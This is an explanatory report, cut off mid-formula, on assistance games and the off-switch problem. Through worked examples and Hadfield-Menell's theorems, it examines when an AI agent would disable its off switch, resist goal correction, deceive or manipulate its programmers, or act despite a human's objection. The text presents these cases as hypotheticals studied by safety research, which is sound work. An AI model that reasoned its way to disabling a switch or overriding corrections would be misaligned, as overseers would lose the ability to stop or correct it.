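# Whether assistance games keep AI agents shutdownable when they learn human values imperfectly

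## Shutdown, corrigibility and learning what people want

An assistance game is a mathematical model of an AI agent that works for a person without knowing in advance what the person wants. The person knows the goal, and the agent has to infer it from what the person does. Both are scored by the person's preferences. Stuart Russell and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed the model in 2016 as an alternative to writing down a goal for a machine to pursue. They also claimed that such an agent is safer because it has a reason to let people shut it down. A person's decision to press the off switch is evidence about the goal they share. Critics answer that the agent can lose this reason if it learns incorrectly, and that people most need an off switch when something in the agent is faulty.

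### Utility, expectation and belief

A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. For example, a person's utility function for breakfast drinks might give coffee 10, tea 6 and no drink 0. The numbers serve only to compare options, so doubling all of them would not change the person's choices.

Most choices have uncertain results. The expected utility of a choice is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the only coffee is at a café that opens on half of all mornings, and the walk there leaves no time to make tea. Going out has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, while tea at home has a guaranteed utility of 6. An expected-utility maximiser therefore stays in and drinks tea, even though it prefers coffee.

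The probabilities change as evidence comes in. A host who knows nothing about a guest might think the guest is equally likely to prefer coffee or tea. This starting belief is the prior. The guest then takes a coffee from a tray. If the host thinks that coffee lovers do this nine times in ten and tea lovers two times in ten, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%, that the guest prefers coffee. This new belief is the posterior. It depends on both what the guest did and how the host assumes guests behave. A host who thought that guests take whatever is nearest would have learned nothing about the guest's preference.

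One reason to model an AI agent as maximising expected utility is that an agent that doesn't act this way can be exploited. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made this argument in a 2008 talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), using the example of a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes fuel driving in circles. He predicted that self-improving systems would find and remove such flaws in themselves. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that it may not be obvious that artificial agents are goal-optimisers. Defenders and critics of assistance games mostly assume that they are.

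### Why an agent with a fixed goal avoids shutdown

Omohundro gave the example of a chess robot. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so it gives a very low score to any course of action that leads to shutdown, and it will act to prevent shutdown. Omohundro (2016) reports in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that his nine-year-old nephew easily understands this, while very smart adults still dispute it.

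Russell uses the example of a household robot fetching coffee. On slides hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), he writes, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and in a later deck at CAIML, a research centre in Vienna, he concludes that the robot must disable its off switch. Suppose, for illustration, that a delivered coffee is worth 1 to the robot and everything else is worth 0. If the robot thinks there is a 10% chance that someone will press the switch on the way, leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 0.9. Disabling it takes a moment and brings a 2% risk of spilling the coffee, for an expected utility of 0.98, so the robot disables it. The robot needs no fear or urge to live to make this choice. Self-preservation is only a subgoal, and as Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot otherwise indifferent between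 life and death would still avoid death.

The same reasoning gives an agent an incentive to protect its goal from change. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) consider an agent that maximises some utility function U and then discovers that its programmers meant to give it a different one, U\*. The discovery gives the agent no reason to accept a correction, because it evaluates the change by U, and by U a future spent maximising U\* looks bad. So it has an incentive to stop the programmers from changing its utility function, and perhaps to deceive them about whether a change is necessary.

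Soares and his co-authors agree that building a shutdown switch into a simple machine is straightforward. The difficulty starts with an agent capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, talking the programmers out of pressing the button, or building other agents that have no button. Soares and his co-authors also object to adding a penalty to the utility function for each of these, because the agent would then have an incentive to search for ways of influencing its programmers that the wording of the penalty doesn't cover. They think it unwise to run a search that would harm people if it succeeded, even if everybody expects it to fail.

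Thorstad argues that an agent will not necessarily pursue a subgoal just because it would help. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He is mainly arguing against a much larger claim than the one about off switches, namely that AI agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. His objection counts against generalizing from the coffee robot to AI systems in general. It does not apply to the coffee robot itself, which by construction has one goal and no scruples, so it still picks 0.98 over 0.9. Scruples also restrain an agent only if its designers gave it the right ones, and an off switch is supposed to hedge against their failing to do so.

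### Shutdownable, corrigible, obedient

The word "corrigible" covers more than switching off. For Soares and colleagues a corrigible agent tolerates or assists many kinds of outside correction, and they set at least these conditions:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive the programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
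4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, including when it modifies itself or creates new systems.

Shutdownability is a lower standard than corrigibility. A shutdownable agent shuts down when told to and does not try to prevent the instruction or its effect. An agent might notice a loose wire behind its off switch, which it did nothing to loosen, and keep working without telling anyone. It has not resisted shutdown, so it may count as shutdownable, but it is not corrigible because it fails the third condition.

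Obedience is different from corrigibility. An obedient agent carries out any order, even one to build a second machine with no off switch, which would break the fourth condition. A corrigible agent may decline to make the coffee, provided that it lets people correct or stop it for declining. Obedience is also not always desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

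It also matters whether an agent stops as a matter of policy or because it has worked out that stopping is best. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the lead author of the 2016 papers on assistance games, and his host Daniel Filan contrast "calculated" deference with the uncalculated kind. Deferring here means letting the human decide whether to go ahead. A purely obedient agent defers regardless of what it believes, while an agent in an assistance game defers when it estimates that doing so will serve the human better than the alternatives. The second agent's deference can be no better than that estimate.

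Before assistance games, the best-known attempt to make a goal-driven agent shutdownable was utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, the aim is a switch that the agent will keep in working order but will neither prevent people from pressing nor cause them to press. A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't achieve this. If the reward is too small, the agent stops people from pressing the button, and if it is too large, the agent gets itself shut down, if necessary by behaving so alarmingly that someone rushes to press. The designers therefore set the reward equal to what the agent would otherwise have expected to get, so that it gains nothing by preventing or causing a press. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent does shut down on command, but it will not give up even the smallest amount of reward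 to make sure that the machines it builds do so too. It can also come to press its own button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails, so that simply watching is worth 5. If the agent builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The expected value without a press becomes 10, so the agent also gets 10 for shutting down. It therefore builds the arm, because it then gets 10 whichever way the coin lands.

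### Learning the goal from behaviour

Indifference takes the agent's goal as given and adjusts its payoffs. The Berkeley group started from the goal itself, building on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers what someone values from what they do. Ordinary planning produces behaviour from a reward function (a utility function that scores the steps along the way). IRL works backwards from behaviour to the reward function that would explain it, usually assuming that the behaviour is optimal or nearly so.

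Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) alone does not produce a helpful robot. A robot that watches someone's morning routine, infers that they strongly prefer coffee and adopts that preference as its own will try to drink coffee itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) fixes this by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximizing the human's reward, while leaving it to learn what that reward is. The paper also drops the assumption that the human acts as if nobody were watching. A person who knows the robot is learning can teach it better by explaining the steps and showing it where the spare beans are than by simply making coffee efficiently.

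Their formal definition describes a game between a human, H, and a robot, R, in which a parameter θ represents what the human values. The game starts with a random draw of θ and the state of the world from a prior that both players know, but only H sees θ. At each step, both players see the state s, choose actions, and see each other's choices. The same reward, R(s, a<sup>H</sup>, a<sup>R</sup>; θ), is then added to both players' totals, where a<sup>H</sup> and a<sup>R</sup> are their actions. This shared payoff gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so nobody has to program in either behavior. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell calls this cooperative version of IRL (CIRL) the simplest base case of a wider family of assistance games. The distinction doesn't affect the analysis of shutdown, so this report uses "assistance game" for both.

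In one of their examples, H values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. H moves first and can make two items in any mix. R then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. R begins with every value of θ equally likely and assumes that H makes whatever H likes best. If θ is 0.52, H slightly prefers paperclips and makes two. R then knows only that θ is above 0.5, so it puts the average at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips. These are worth 46.8 to H, whereas 50 of each would have been worth 50. Making one of each is a slightly worse choice for H in itself, but it would have led to a better result if R had read it as a sign that H was nearly indifferent. Both players have the same interests and R makes no reasoning error. The loss comes from R's assumption about how H's values relate to H's behaviour.

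By contrast, a robot given a fixed reward function may treat its owner as an obstacle. In an example that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues borrow from a standard textbook, a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again, over and over. An owner who switches it off would stop it from earning more reward. For a robot in an assistance game, the owner's reaching for the switch is evidence that θ is not what the robot supposed. Uncertainty about θ would make no difference if the robot had no way to learn more. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe in their paper on the off switch, it could then replace its range of possible reward functions with their average and behave exactly like an agent with a fixed one. The robot behaves differently because the human knows something it does not and acts on that knowledge. From this they derive a theorem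 that, under certain assumptions, such a robot does best to leave its switch alone.

In an assistance game there is always an optimal pair of strategies in which the robot's action depends only on the current state and its belief about θ, so a shout or a press of the switch affects what it does by changing that belief. Soares and colleagues had described a difficulty with relying on such learning a year before the model appeared. Their example is an agent that is uncertain about its utility function and has been told to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans. Its programmers count on being able to voice their dissatisfaction if it behaves alarmingly. The agent will learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it will still resist anyone who tries to turn it off to stop it drugging people, because the programmers' mistake was in how they told it to work out what is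 good, and no amount of learning by that method will reveal the mistake.

Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) turned the worry into an objection to assistance games in particular. He writes that a shutdown button is meant to stop the system when all other assurances have failed, so it has to protect against design errors. But in an assistance game, the agent's response to the button is itself a product of the design, since it depends on the agent's prior, the goals it can represent, and its assumptions about how people behave. An error in any of these might therefore stop the button from working.

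## Why an agent unsure of human values accepts being switched off

The force of Carey's objection depends on what the off-switch theorem assumes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published the theorem in 2017, in the final version of *The Off-Switch Game*. The idea behind it needs no mathematics, and Russell presents it as the robot's reasoning on lecture slides hosted by CAIML. The human might switch the robot off, but only if it is doing something wrong. The robot doesn't know exactly what counts as wrong, but it knows that it doesn't want to do it. So it should let the human switch it off. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell goes further and writes that the robot benefits from being switched off in this situation. The mathematics shows how strong the robot's reason for allowing it is, and how unreliable the human can be before that reason disappears.

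### The off-switch game

Imagine a household robot that is considering whether to throw out a pile of old magazines. The pile may be clutter, or the owner may be keeping it. The off-switch game reduces situations like this to one robot, one human and one possible action. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, without giving the human a chance to intervene. Disabling the off switch is one way to do this.
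- It can defer, which means announcing the action and waiting. The human then either lets the robot go ahead or switches it off.
- It can switch itself off.

Let U be the utility of the action to the human, measured against the robot being off. Being off therefore counts as 0, and U is negative if the action does harm. The robot and the human share these payoffs:

| Robot's move | Human would switch it off | Human would let it go ahead |
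| --- | --- | --- |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Defer | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The human knows U, while the robot has only a belief about it, meaning a probability for each value U might take. Russell argues that she can't simply tell the robot, because she "knows" her utility function only in the sense that she acts as if she did, much as people can hear the difference between "cat" and "cut" without being able to write down a rule for it.

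Hadfield-Menell and colleagues intend the game, like the Prisoner's Dilemma, to stand in for messier situations. They suggest that at the extreme, the human could represent the whole human race and the robot could represent all AI systems.

Write π(U) for the probability that the human lets the robot go ahead when the action is worth U. A robot that defers gets U with this probability and 0 otherwise, so deferring has an expected utility of E[π(U) × U], where E stands for the average over everything the robot thinks U might be. The robot's best alternative is either to act at once, which is worth E[U], or to switch itself off, which is worth 0. The incentive to defer, Δ, is the difference between the two:

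Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

The robot defers if Δ is positive and does something else if Δ is negative.

Suppose the robot thinks throwing out the magazines is worth +10 with probability 0.9 (they are clutter) and −10 with probability 0.1 (the owner wants them). Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. If the owner never makes a mistake, deferring has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so Δ is 1. The whole gain comes from the 10% chance that the owner wants the magazines, in which case deferring avoids a loss of 10.

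### Why deferring to a flawless human is never worse

Theorem 1 extends this result to any belief the robot might have. It assumes that the human lets the action go ahead if U is zero or more and stops it if U is negative. The proof compares deferring with each of the alternatives.

1. Compare deferring with acting at once. If U is zero or more, the human lets the robot go ahead and the two come to the same thing. If U is negative, acting yields U and deferring yields 0, so deferring is better by the size of the harm. On average, deferring gains Pr(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0], which is the probability that the action is harmful multiplied by the average harm when it is.
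2. Compare deferring with switching off. If U is negative, both yield 0. If U is positive, deferring yields U and switching off yields nothing. On average, deferring gains Pr(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0].
3. Δ is the smaller of these two gains, because it measures deferring against the better alternative. Neither gain can be negative, so Δ can't be negative either. If the robot gives some probability to the action being harmful and some to its being beneficial, both gains are above zero and deferring is strictly the best move.

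In the magazines example, the two gains are 1 and 9. The gain of 9 over switching off matters because utility indifference could lead an agent to press its own shutdown button. A robot in the off-switch game has no such incentive, because by switching itself off it would lose the benefit of every case in which the human would have said yes.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example of Russell's in which a robot, Rob, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value to her from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice says yes, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. If the range instead runs from −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure she would want the hotel. Booking without asking is then worth 40,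 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob should still ask, but the advantage of asking falls from 8 to 0.5.

The theorem therefore guarantees a positive incentive, but not necessarily a large one. In the game, asking Alice doesn't lower her utility. If Rob had to wake her at three in the morning to ask, and this lowered her utility by 1, he would do better to book without asking, even though she would have answered perfectly.

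The argument also requires the human's decision to be connected to U. If a faulty off switch turns the robot off at random half the time, leaving the magazines to the switch is worth 4, half the 8 the robot expects from acting at once, so it would rather act. For any fixed probability p of going ahead, the robot expects p × E[U], which is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a switch to a lightning strike. They argue that the shutdown problem as Soares and colleagues set it up is essentially this case, and that this is why the best result there was an agent indifferent to the switch. A robot can have a positive reason to allow shutdown if it takes the press as a judgement about its action.

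Finally, the robot needs to be uncertain. Suppose it is sure that the action is worth some particular amount u. Putting this into the definition of Δ gives two cases:

- If u is positive, the best alternative is to act, and Δ = π(u) × u − u = −u × (1 − π(u)). This is negative if there is any chance that the human switches the robot off.
- If u is negative, the best alternative is to switch off, and Δ = π(u) × u. This is negative if there is any chance that the human lets the robot go ahead.

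So Δ is never positive for a robot that is certain, and it is zero only when the human is sure to do what the robot would have done anyway. (The paper's preprint swaps the two cases of this formula, but the conclusion is correct.) A robot that is sure the magazines are clutter gains nothing from asking even an owner who never makes mistakes, and if it thinks she makes a mistake one time in a thousand, it prefers not to ask.

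Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that an off switch can still be useful when the robot is certain of the human's utility function, because the human may know a fact about the world that the robot doesn't. A robot might know that its owner hates losing things she needs, but not that one of her magazines contains her only copy of an article she is writing about. The argument works in such a case only if the robot's uncertainty about U includes uncertainty about facts of this kind.

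### Deferring as a way of getting free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe Theorem 1 as exactly analogous to an older result about the value of information, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Good considered someone who has to choose among several options and can first look at some evidence at no cost. Write f for an option and X for what the evidence might turn out to be. His theorem is:

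Σ Pr(X) × max<sub>f</sub> E[f | X] ≥ max<sub>f</sub> E[f]

The right-hand side is the expected utility of choosing now. The left-hand side is the expected utility of seeing the evidence X before choosing the best option, averaged over the possible values of X. Whatever X turns out to be, the chooser can still pick the option they would have picked without it, so they do at least as well as that option for each X, and therefore on average. They do strictly better if some possible value of X would change their mind.

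Reading the forecast helps someone decide about an umbrella only if a good forecast would lead them to leave it at home, which makes their bag lighter on dry days.

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn from the human's decision whether U, the utility of its proposed action, is positive or negative. A robot that learned this and could then choose freely would act only if U were positive. A human who makes no mistakes produces the same result by letting the robot go ahead or switching it off, so deferring to her is worth as much to the robot as learning what she knows.

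Neth explains that Good's theorem requires the chooser to maximise expected utility and be certain of updating by Bayes' rule. Looking at the evidence must also leave the available options and their values unchanged. This last condition raises the question of whether a robot might tamper with the human's answer, but within the game it has no reason to. Deferring is worth E[π(U) × U], which is highest when the human says yes to every beneficial action and no to every harmful one. If the human already answers this way, persuading them to answer differently could only make the robot worse off. Russell makes a similar point about rewards in general, that a robot loses by masking the signal it learns from.

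Neth points out that Rob's proposal might change Alice's preferences, and that Rob may have an incentive to make them easier to satisfy. Russell's solution is to score the robot by what the human originally wanted. This works in theory, but the theorem does not establish it, because U in the off-switch game is fixed before the robot moves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the incentive to manipulate the human for future work.

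### When the human makes mistakes

Nobody is flawless. The simplest way to include mistakes is to suppose that the human gives the wrong answer at some fixed rate e, whether the right answer is yes or no. The robot with the magazines then expects the following from deferring:

- With probability 0.9 the magazines are clutter. The human correctly says yes with probability 1 − e, which is worth 10. Otherwise she says no and the robot gets 0.
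- With probability 0.1 the owner wants them. The human wrongly says yes with probability e, which is worth −10. Otherwise she says no and the robot gets 0.

Deferring is worth 0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 10 = 9 − 10e. Acting at once is still worth 8, so the robot defers only while e is below 0.1. With an error rate of 5%, deferring is worth 8.5 and the robot asks. With an error rate of 20%, deferring is worth 7 and the robot throws out the magazines without asking.

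The threshold of 0.1 is the robot's estimate of its own chance of being wrong. When wrongly acting is as bad as wrongly failing to act, the robot defers to a human if it estimates that she makes mistakes less often than it would by acting. If it became 96% sure that the magazines were clutter, it would stop deferring to a human with a 5% error rate, even though she would be just as reliable as before.

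The same result follows from what the robot would believe after the human says no. With an error rate of 20%, she says no in 26% of all cases, wrongly in 18% (when the magazines are clutter) and rightly in 8%. After a no, the robot would still think it 69% likely that the magazines are clutter, and would still want to throw them out. With an error rate of 5%, a no would lower that probability to 32%, and the robot would agree that it should stop.

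For any belief the robot holds and any kind of human error, the expected gain from deferring rather than acting at once is the probability that the human says no multiplied by −E[U | no], where U is the action's utility. This gain is positive only if hearing no would make the robot expect the action to do harm. So a robot that would otherwise act leaves its off switch alone only if a press would convince it that it was wrong. Carey objects to this dependence on the robot's beliefs.

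The analogy with free information breaks down at the same point, as Neth argues. Someone who looks at evidence can disregard it, but a robot that has left its switch connected can't go ahead if the human says no. Suppose the robot could hear her answer and still choose what to do. With an error rate of 20%, it would throw out the magazines whatever she said, so listening would be worth 8, the same as not listening. Deferring is worth only 7, because the robot must accept refusals that it thinks are probably mistaken. Good's theorem does not apply to that obligation, so a robot can satisfy every condition of the theorem and still refuse to defer.

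If the stakes are uneven, the permissible human error rate can be much lower than the robot's probability of being wrong. In the second version of the hotel example, Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the booking, as confident as the robot in the magazine example. But a mistaken no would lose Alice a hotel worth 45 to her on average, while a mistaken yes would give her one worth −5. If she answers wrongly at rate e, asking is worth 0.9 × (1 − e) × 45 − 0.1 × e × 5 = 40.5 − 41e. This falls below 40, the value of booking outright, once e exceeds about 1.2%. Neth observes that one can construct a similar example for any error rate above zero by making Rob more confident.

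The same arithmetic can work in the owner's favour. If losing the magazines were worth −90 rather than −10, the expected harm of throwing them out would equal the expected benefit, and the robot would defer to anyone who was right more than half the time. The robot therefore tolerates more human error when a mistake would be disastrous, but only if its estimates reflect how bad the mistake would be.

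### A formula for uncertain robots and fallible humans

People do not usually make mistakes at a fixed rate. They are more likely to give a careless answer about something that hardly matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a noisily rational human, who lets the action go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−U/β</sup>)

Here e is the constant 2.718…, and β measures how unreliable the human is. She almost never makes a mistake when β is close to zero, and her choices are close to random when it is very large. With β at 5, she approves an action worth 1 to her only 55% of the time, but one worth 10 about 88% of the time and one worth 20 about 98% of the time.

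They then assume that the robot's belief about U is a bell curve (a normal or Gaussian distribution) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The mean is the robot's best guess at what the action is worth, and the standard deviation is how far off it thinks that guess might be. A standard fact about bell curves says that for any smooth function f, with slope f′,

E[U × f(U)] = μ × E[f(U)] + σ² × E[f′(U)]

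If f is the human's policy π, the left-hand side is the value of deferring. The remaining step is to subtract the best alternative.

- If μ is positive, the best alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting it leaves Δ = σ²E[π′] − μ × (1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the probability that the human switches the robot off.
- If μ is negative, the best alternative is to switch off, which is worth 0. This leaves Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ| × E[π], where E[π] is the probability that the human tells the robot to go ahead.

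In both cases the last factor is the probability that the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call such an event a correction, C. Their Theorem 2 combines the two cases:

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

The variance, σ², measures the robot's uncertainty. The slope, π′, is how quickly the human's probability of approving an action rises with its value to her, and E[π′] is the average slope over the values the robot thinks U might have. Together, σ² and E[π′] give the benefit of the human's knowledge, which is greater when the robot has more to learn and when her decisions follow U more closely. The size of the robot's best guess, |μ|, is how much it expects to lose each time someone overrules it for no reason. Multiplying |μ| by Pr(C) gives the expected loss if corrections were random. The robot defers if the benefit is greater than this loss.

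The example below shows how the two terms compete. It uses a normal distribution with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 6, the same as in the belief about the magazines. Theorem 2 also holds for other smooth policies, and the calculations are easier if the human decides by her own estimate of U, with a normally distributed error. The second column below gives the standard deviation of that error.

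| Robot's uncertainty (σ) | Human's error | Benefit of her knowledge | Loss from corrections | Δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.05 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.09 | 1.38 | −0.30 |
| 10 | 6 | 2.70 | 1.97 | 0.73 |

A more error-prone human overrules the robot more often, and fewer of her corrections are justified. Once her errors are as large as the robot's uncertainty, the robot prefers to act. If its uncertainty rises from 6 to 10, it defers to her again. With a flawless human, Δ is never negative, but it shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more certain. Halving σ from 6 to 3 in the first row would reduce Δ from 0.25 to about 0.004.

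The formula implies that if μ is 0, the robot loses nothing from corrections, so it defers to any noisily rational human, however unreliable. It also implies that the robot never defers if E[π′] is negative, meaning that the human is on the whole more likely to stop an action the better it is. The example of the toddler in the self-driving car is close to the opposite of the first case, because the car is nearly certain that it should keep driving to preschool, and the child's choice gives it almost no information about whether it should.

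In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) object that the analysis above models the human as an irrational player and calculates the robot's best move only under unrealistic assumptions about how the robot's belief and the human's errors are distributed. Theorem 1 allows any belief, so the second criticism doesn't apply to it, but it does apply to the exact formula in Theorem 2, whose derivation uses a property of bell curves. The condition that a press must change the robot's mind is more general, because it follows directly from the definition of Δ.

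### What more uncertainty costs

Uncertainty about what people want can make a robot defer to them, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show why designers should not make it as uncertain as possible. A robot with no notion of what people want would ask permission before acting, but it could not tell which actions were worth proposing.

"The Off-Switch Game" considers a designer who is building a robot for a customer she has never met. She knows from market research how preferences vary across the population, and she knows that the robot will receive a noisy indication of what this customer wants. She can keep the robot uncertain by programming it to believe that the indication is noisier than it is. In the paper's simulations, this strengthens the robot's incentive to defer, but past a certain point it makes the robot less valuable to the customer. The robot is most valuable when its uncertainty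 is exactly what a correct application of Bayes' rule would give.

Suppose, for example, that 70% of customers want tea and 30% want coffee, and that a robot waiter hears orders correctly 90% of the time. When it hears "coffee", it should think it 79% likely that the customer wants coffee, and offer coffee. If its designer has programmed it to believe that it hears correctly only 60% of the time, it puts the probability at 39% and offers tea. Most of these customers refuse the tea, and the robot takes it away. The lower figure makes the robot more uncertain and easier to stop, but it also makes the robot offer the wrong drink to most of the people it hears ordering coffee.

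The loss grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues infer that AI systems will be harder to give an incentive to accept oversight as their decisions become more complex. They advise designers to represent the robot's uncertainty accurately, because too little makes the robot difficult to correct and too much makes it ineffective. A designer who is unsure how well the robot has learned therefore can't add uncertainty until it accepts being switched off without making it less useful.

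### What the theorem assumes

Russell describes the assumptions behind such results as "reasonable (if not strictly true)". For the off-switch game they are:

1. **The agent maximises the human's utility.** Its payoff is U itself, and not an approximation to U that someone has programmed or that the agent has learned.
2. **The agent's belief is correct.** The game draws U from a probability distribution, and the agent's belief is that same distribution. An agent whose prior gave no probability to the action being harmful would have nothing to gain from asking.
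3. **The human's choice tracks that utility.** In Theorem 1 it does so perfectly, and in Theorem 2 it has to do so well enough to outweigh the cost of mistaken corrections. The human must also understand what she is approving, and as Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?*, point out, earlier theoretical work assumes that she knows everything the AI knows.
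4. **The switch is the only source of information.** The agent can't find out about U in any other way, for instance by watching the human for another week, so it has to defer if it wants to learn more.
5. **There is one round.** The agent proposes one action, waits at no cost for one answer, and the game ends.

Theorem 1 depends less on the second premise than it may seem to. An agent that assumes the human makes no mistakes calculates that Δ is at least zero whatever it believes about U, even if that belief is badly wrong. A realistic agent would have to allow for human mistakes, and whether it defers then depends on how confident it is in its own judgement. Pressing the switch may therefore fail to stop an overconfident agent even when it would stop a well-calibrated one.

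## How the learning of human values can go wrong

Value learning can go wrong in several different ways. Pressing the off switch gives the agent more evidence about what the human wants, so for each fault it matters whether more evidence would correct it.

| What is wrong | Does more evidence correct it? |
| --- | --- |
| The agent has too little data | Yes |
| Its prior gives the true values little weight | Yes, if the agent treats the new evidence as independent of the old |
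| Its prior gives the true values no weight | No |
| Its human model is wrong | Often not, and the agent may become surer of the wrong values |
| Several sets of values fit the behaviour equally well | Only if some other kind of evidence would tell them apart |
| The agent can influence what it learns | No, because the agent affects which evidence it gets |

A lack of data is the mildest way the learning of human values can go wrong. A new robot waiter brings some people the wrong drink, but if its prior and its assumptions about customers are sound, it makes fewer mistakes as it serves more customers. In the meantime, it is unsure what they want, which gives it a reason to defer.

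### How many presses it takes

Suppose the owner of the magazines needs them for an article, so throwing them out is actually worth −10. The household robot assigns this a probability of only 1% and is 99% sure that the pile is clutter and that throwing it out is worth +10. It also thinks the owner gives the wrong answer 5% of the time.

She presses the switch with probability 95% if she wants the magazines, and with probability 5%, by mistake, if they are clutter. A press is 19 times as likely if she wants them, so by Bayes' rule each independent press multiplies the odds that she does by 19. The odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 19 to 99 after one press and 361 to 99 after two.

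| Presses | Probability that she wants the magazines | Expected utility of throwing them out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 9.8 |
| 1 | 16% | 6.8 |
| 2 | 78% | −5.7 |
| 3 | 99% | −9.7 |

After one press the robot would still choose to go ahead, but after two it would choose to stop. A robot with a much worse prior would need surprisingly few extra presses: five if it had started at one in a million, and eight at one in a billion.

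The owner can press the off switch twice only if the robot lets her. In the off-switch game she has one press, and the robot can work out beforehand that it would disagree with that press. Deferring to her is worth 9.4 and acting at once is worth 9.8, so the robot acts. A switch that stopped the robot only on a second independent press would be worth about 9.87. The robot would accept that switch if waiting for her answers reduced that value by less than about 0.07.

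If the robot starts with a probability of zero, no number of presses can raise it, because zero multiplied by 19 is still zero. A robot can start this way even if no designer entered a zero. For example, a robot that describes magazines only by their age and condition can't represent the possibility that its owner is writing an article, so it in effect gives that possibility a probability of zero. Carey's games depend on an error of this kind. The obvious remedy is a prior that gives every possible set of values a probability above zero, if such a prior is attainable.

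Repeated presses can even make such a robot harder to stop. Suppose it is certain that the magazines are clutter, and it thinks there is a 90% chance that the owner errs 5% of the time and a 10% chance that she errs half the time. Because it is certain about the magazines, it can explain a press only as a mistake. After three presses it is 99% sure that she errs half the time, so it will give less weight to what she tells it next.

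The two-press result also depends on the robot treating the second press as a fresh judgement. The robot may instead assume that any mistake of hers has one lasting cause, such as confusing this pile with another. That mistake would lead her to press every time, so the second press gives the robot no new evidence, and the probability stays at 16% however often she presses.

Even a small suspicion of this sort can keep the robot from ever stopping. Let *s* be the probability the robot gives to a lasting confusion that would make her press whatever the magazines were worth. Any run of presses then has a probability of at least *s* even if the magazines are clutter, so the odds that she wants them can never exceed the prior odds divided by *s*. If *s* is 2%, those odds can't exceed 50 to 99, a probability of 34%, and the robot never stops. With equal stakes on both sides, presses can stop it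 only if *s* is below about 1%, roughly the probability it gave at the start to doing harm. A second person pressing helps only if the robot thinks they didn't get the same wrong idea from the same source.

An agent could also make the opposite mistake and treat every press as independent evidence. A toddler who hits the button five times can then overturn a belief the agent held at odds of a million to one. This makes the agent less useful, but doesn't prevent it from stopping.

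### What a learner settles on when its human model is wrong

An agent's model of humans includes assumptions about how often people make mistakes and whether those mistakes are correlated. If the model is wrong, the agent can learn the wrong values even from good data.

For example, a robot might manage the alarm clock of an owner who wants to get up at six but, on eight mornings out of ten, turns the alarm off half asleep and lies in. The robot starts out treating it as equally likely that she wants to get up and that she wants to lie in, and it assumes that she does what she wants on 90% of mornings. Each lie-in therefore multiplies the odds that she wants to lie in by nine, and each early start divides them by nine. After ten typical mornings, the odds are 9<sup>6</sup>, or about 530,000 to 1, that she wants to lie in. Suppose the robot then proposed to cancel the alarm for good, the stakes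 were equal either way, and it assumed that she uses the off switch wrongly 5% of the time. It would take five independent presses of the switch to reverse its conclusion, or 45 if it had watched her for a hundred such mornings.

A Bayesian learner behaves like this quite generally. Given enough data, and under mild conditions, it puts nearly all its belief on whichever of its hypotheses best predicts what it sees, even if all of them are false. The usual measure of how badly a hypothesis predicts is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

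D = Σ q(x) × log(q(x) / p(x)),

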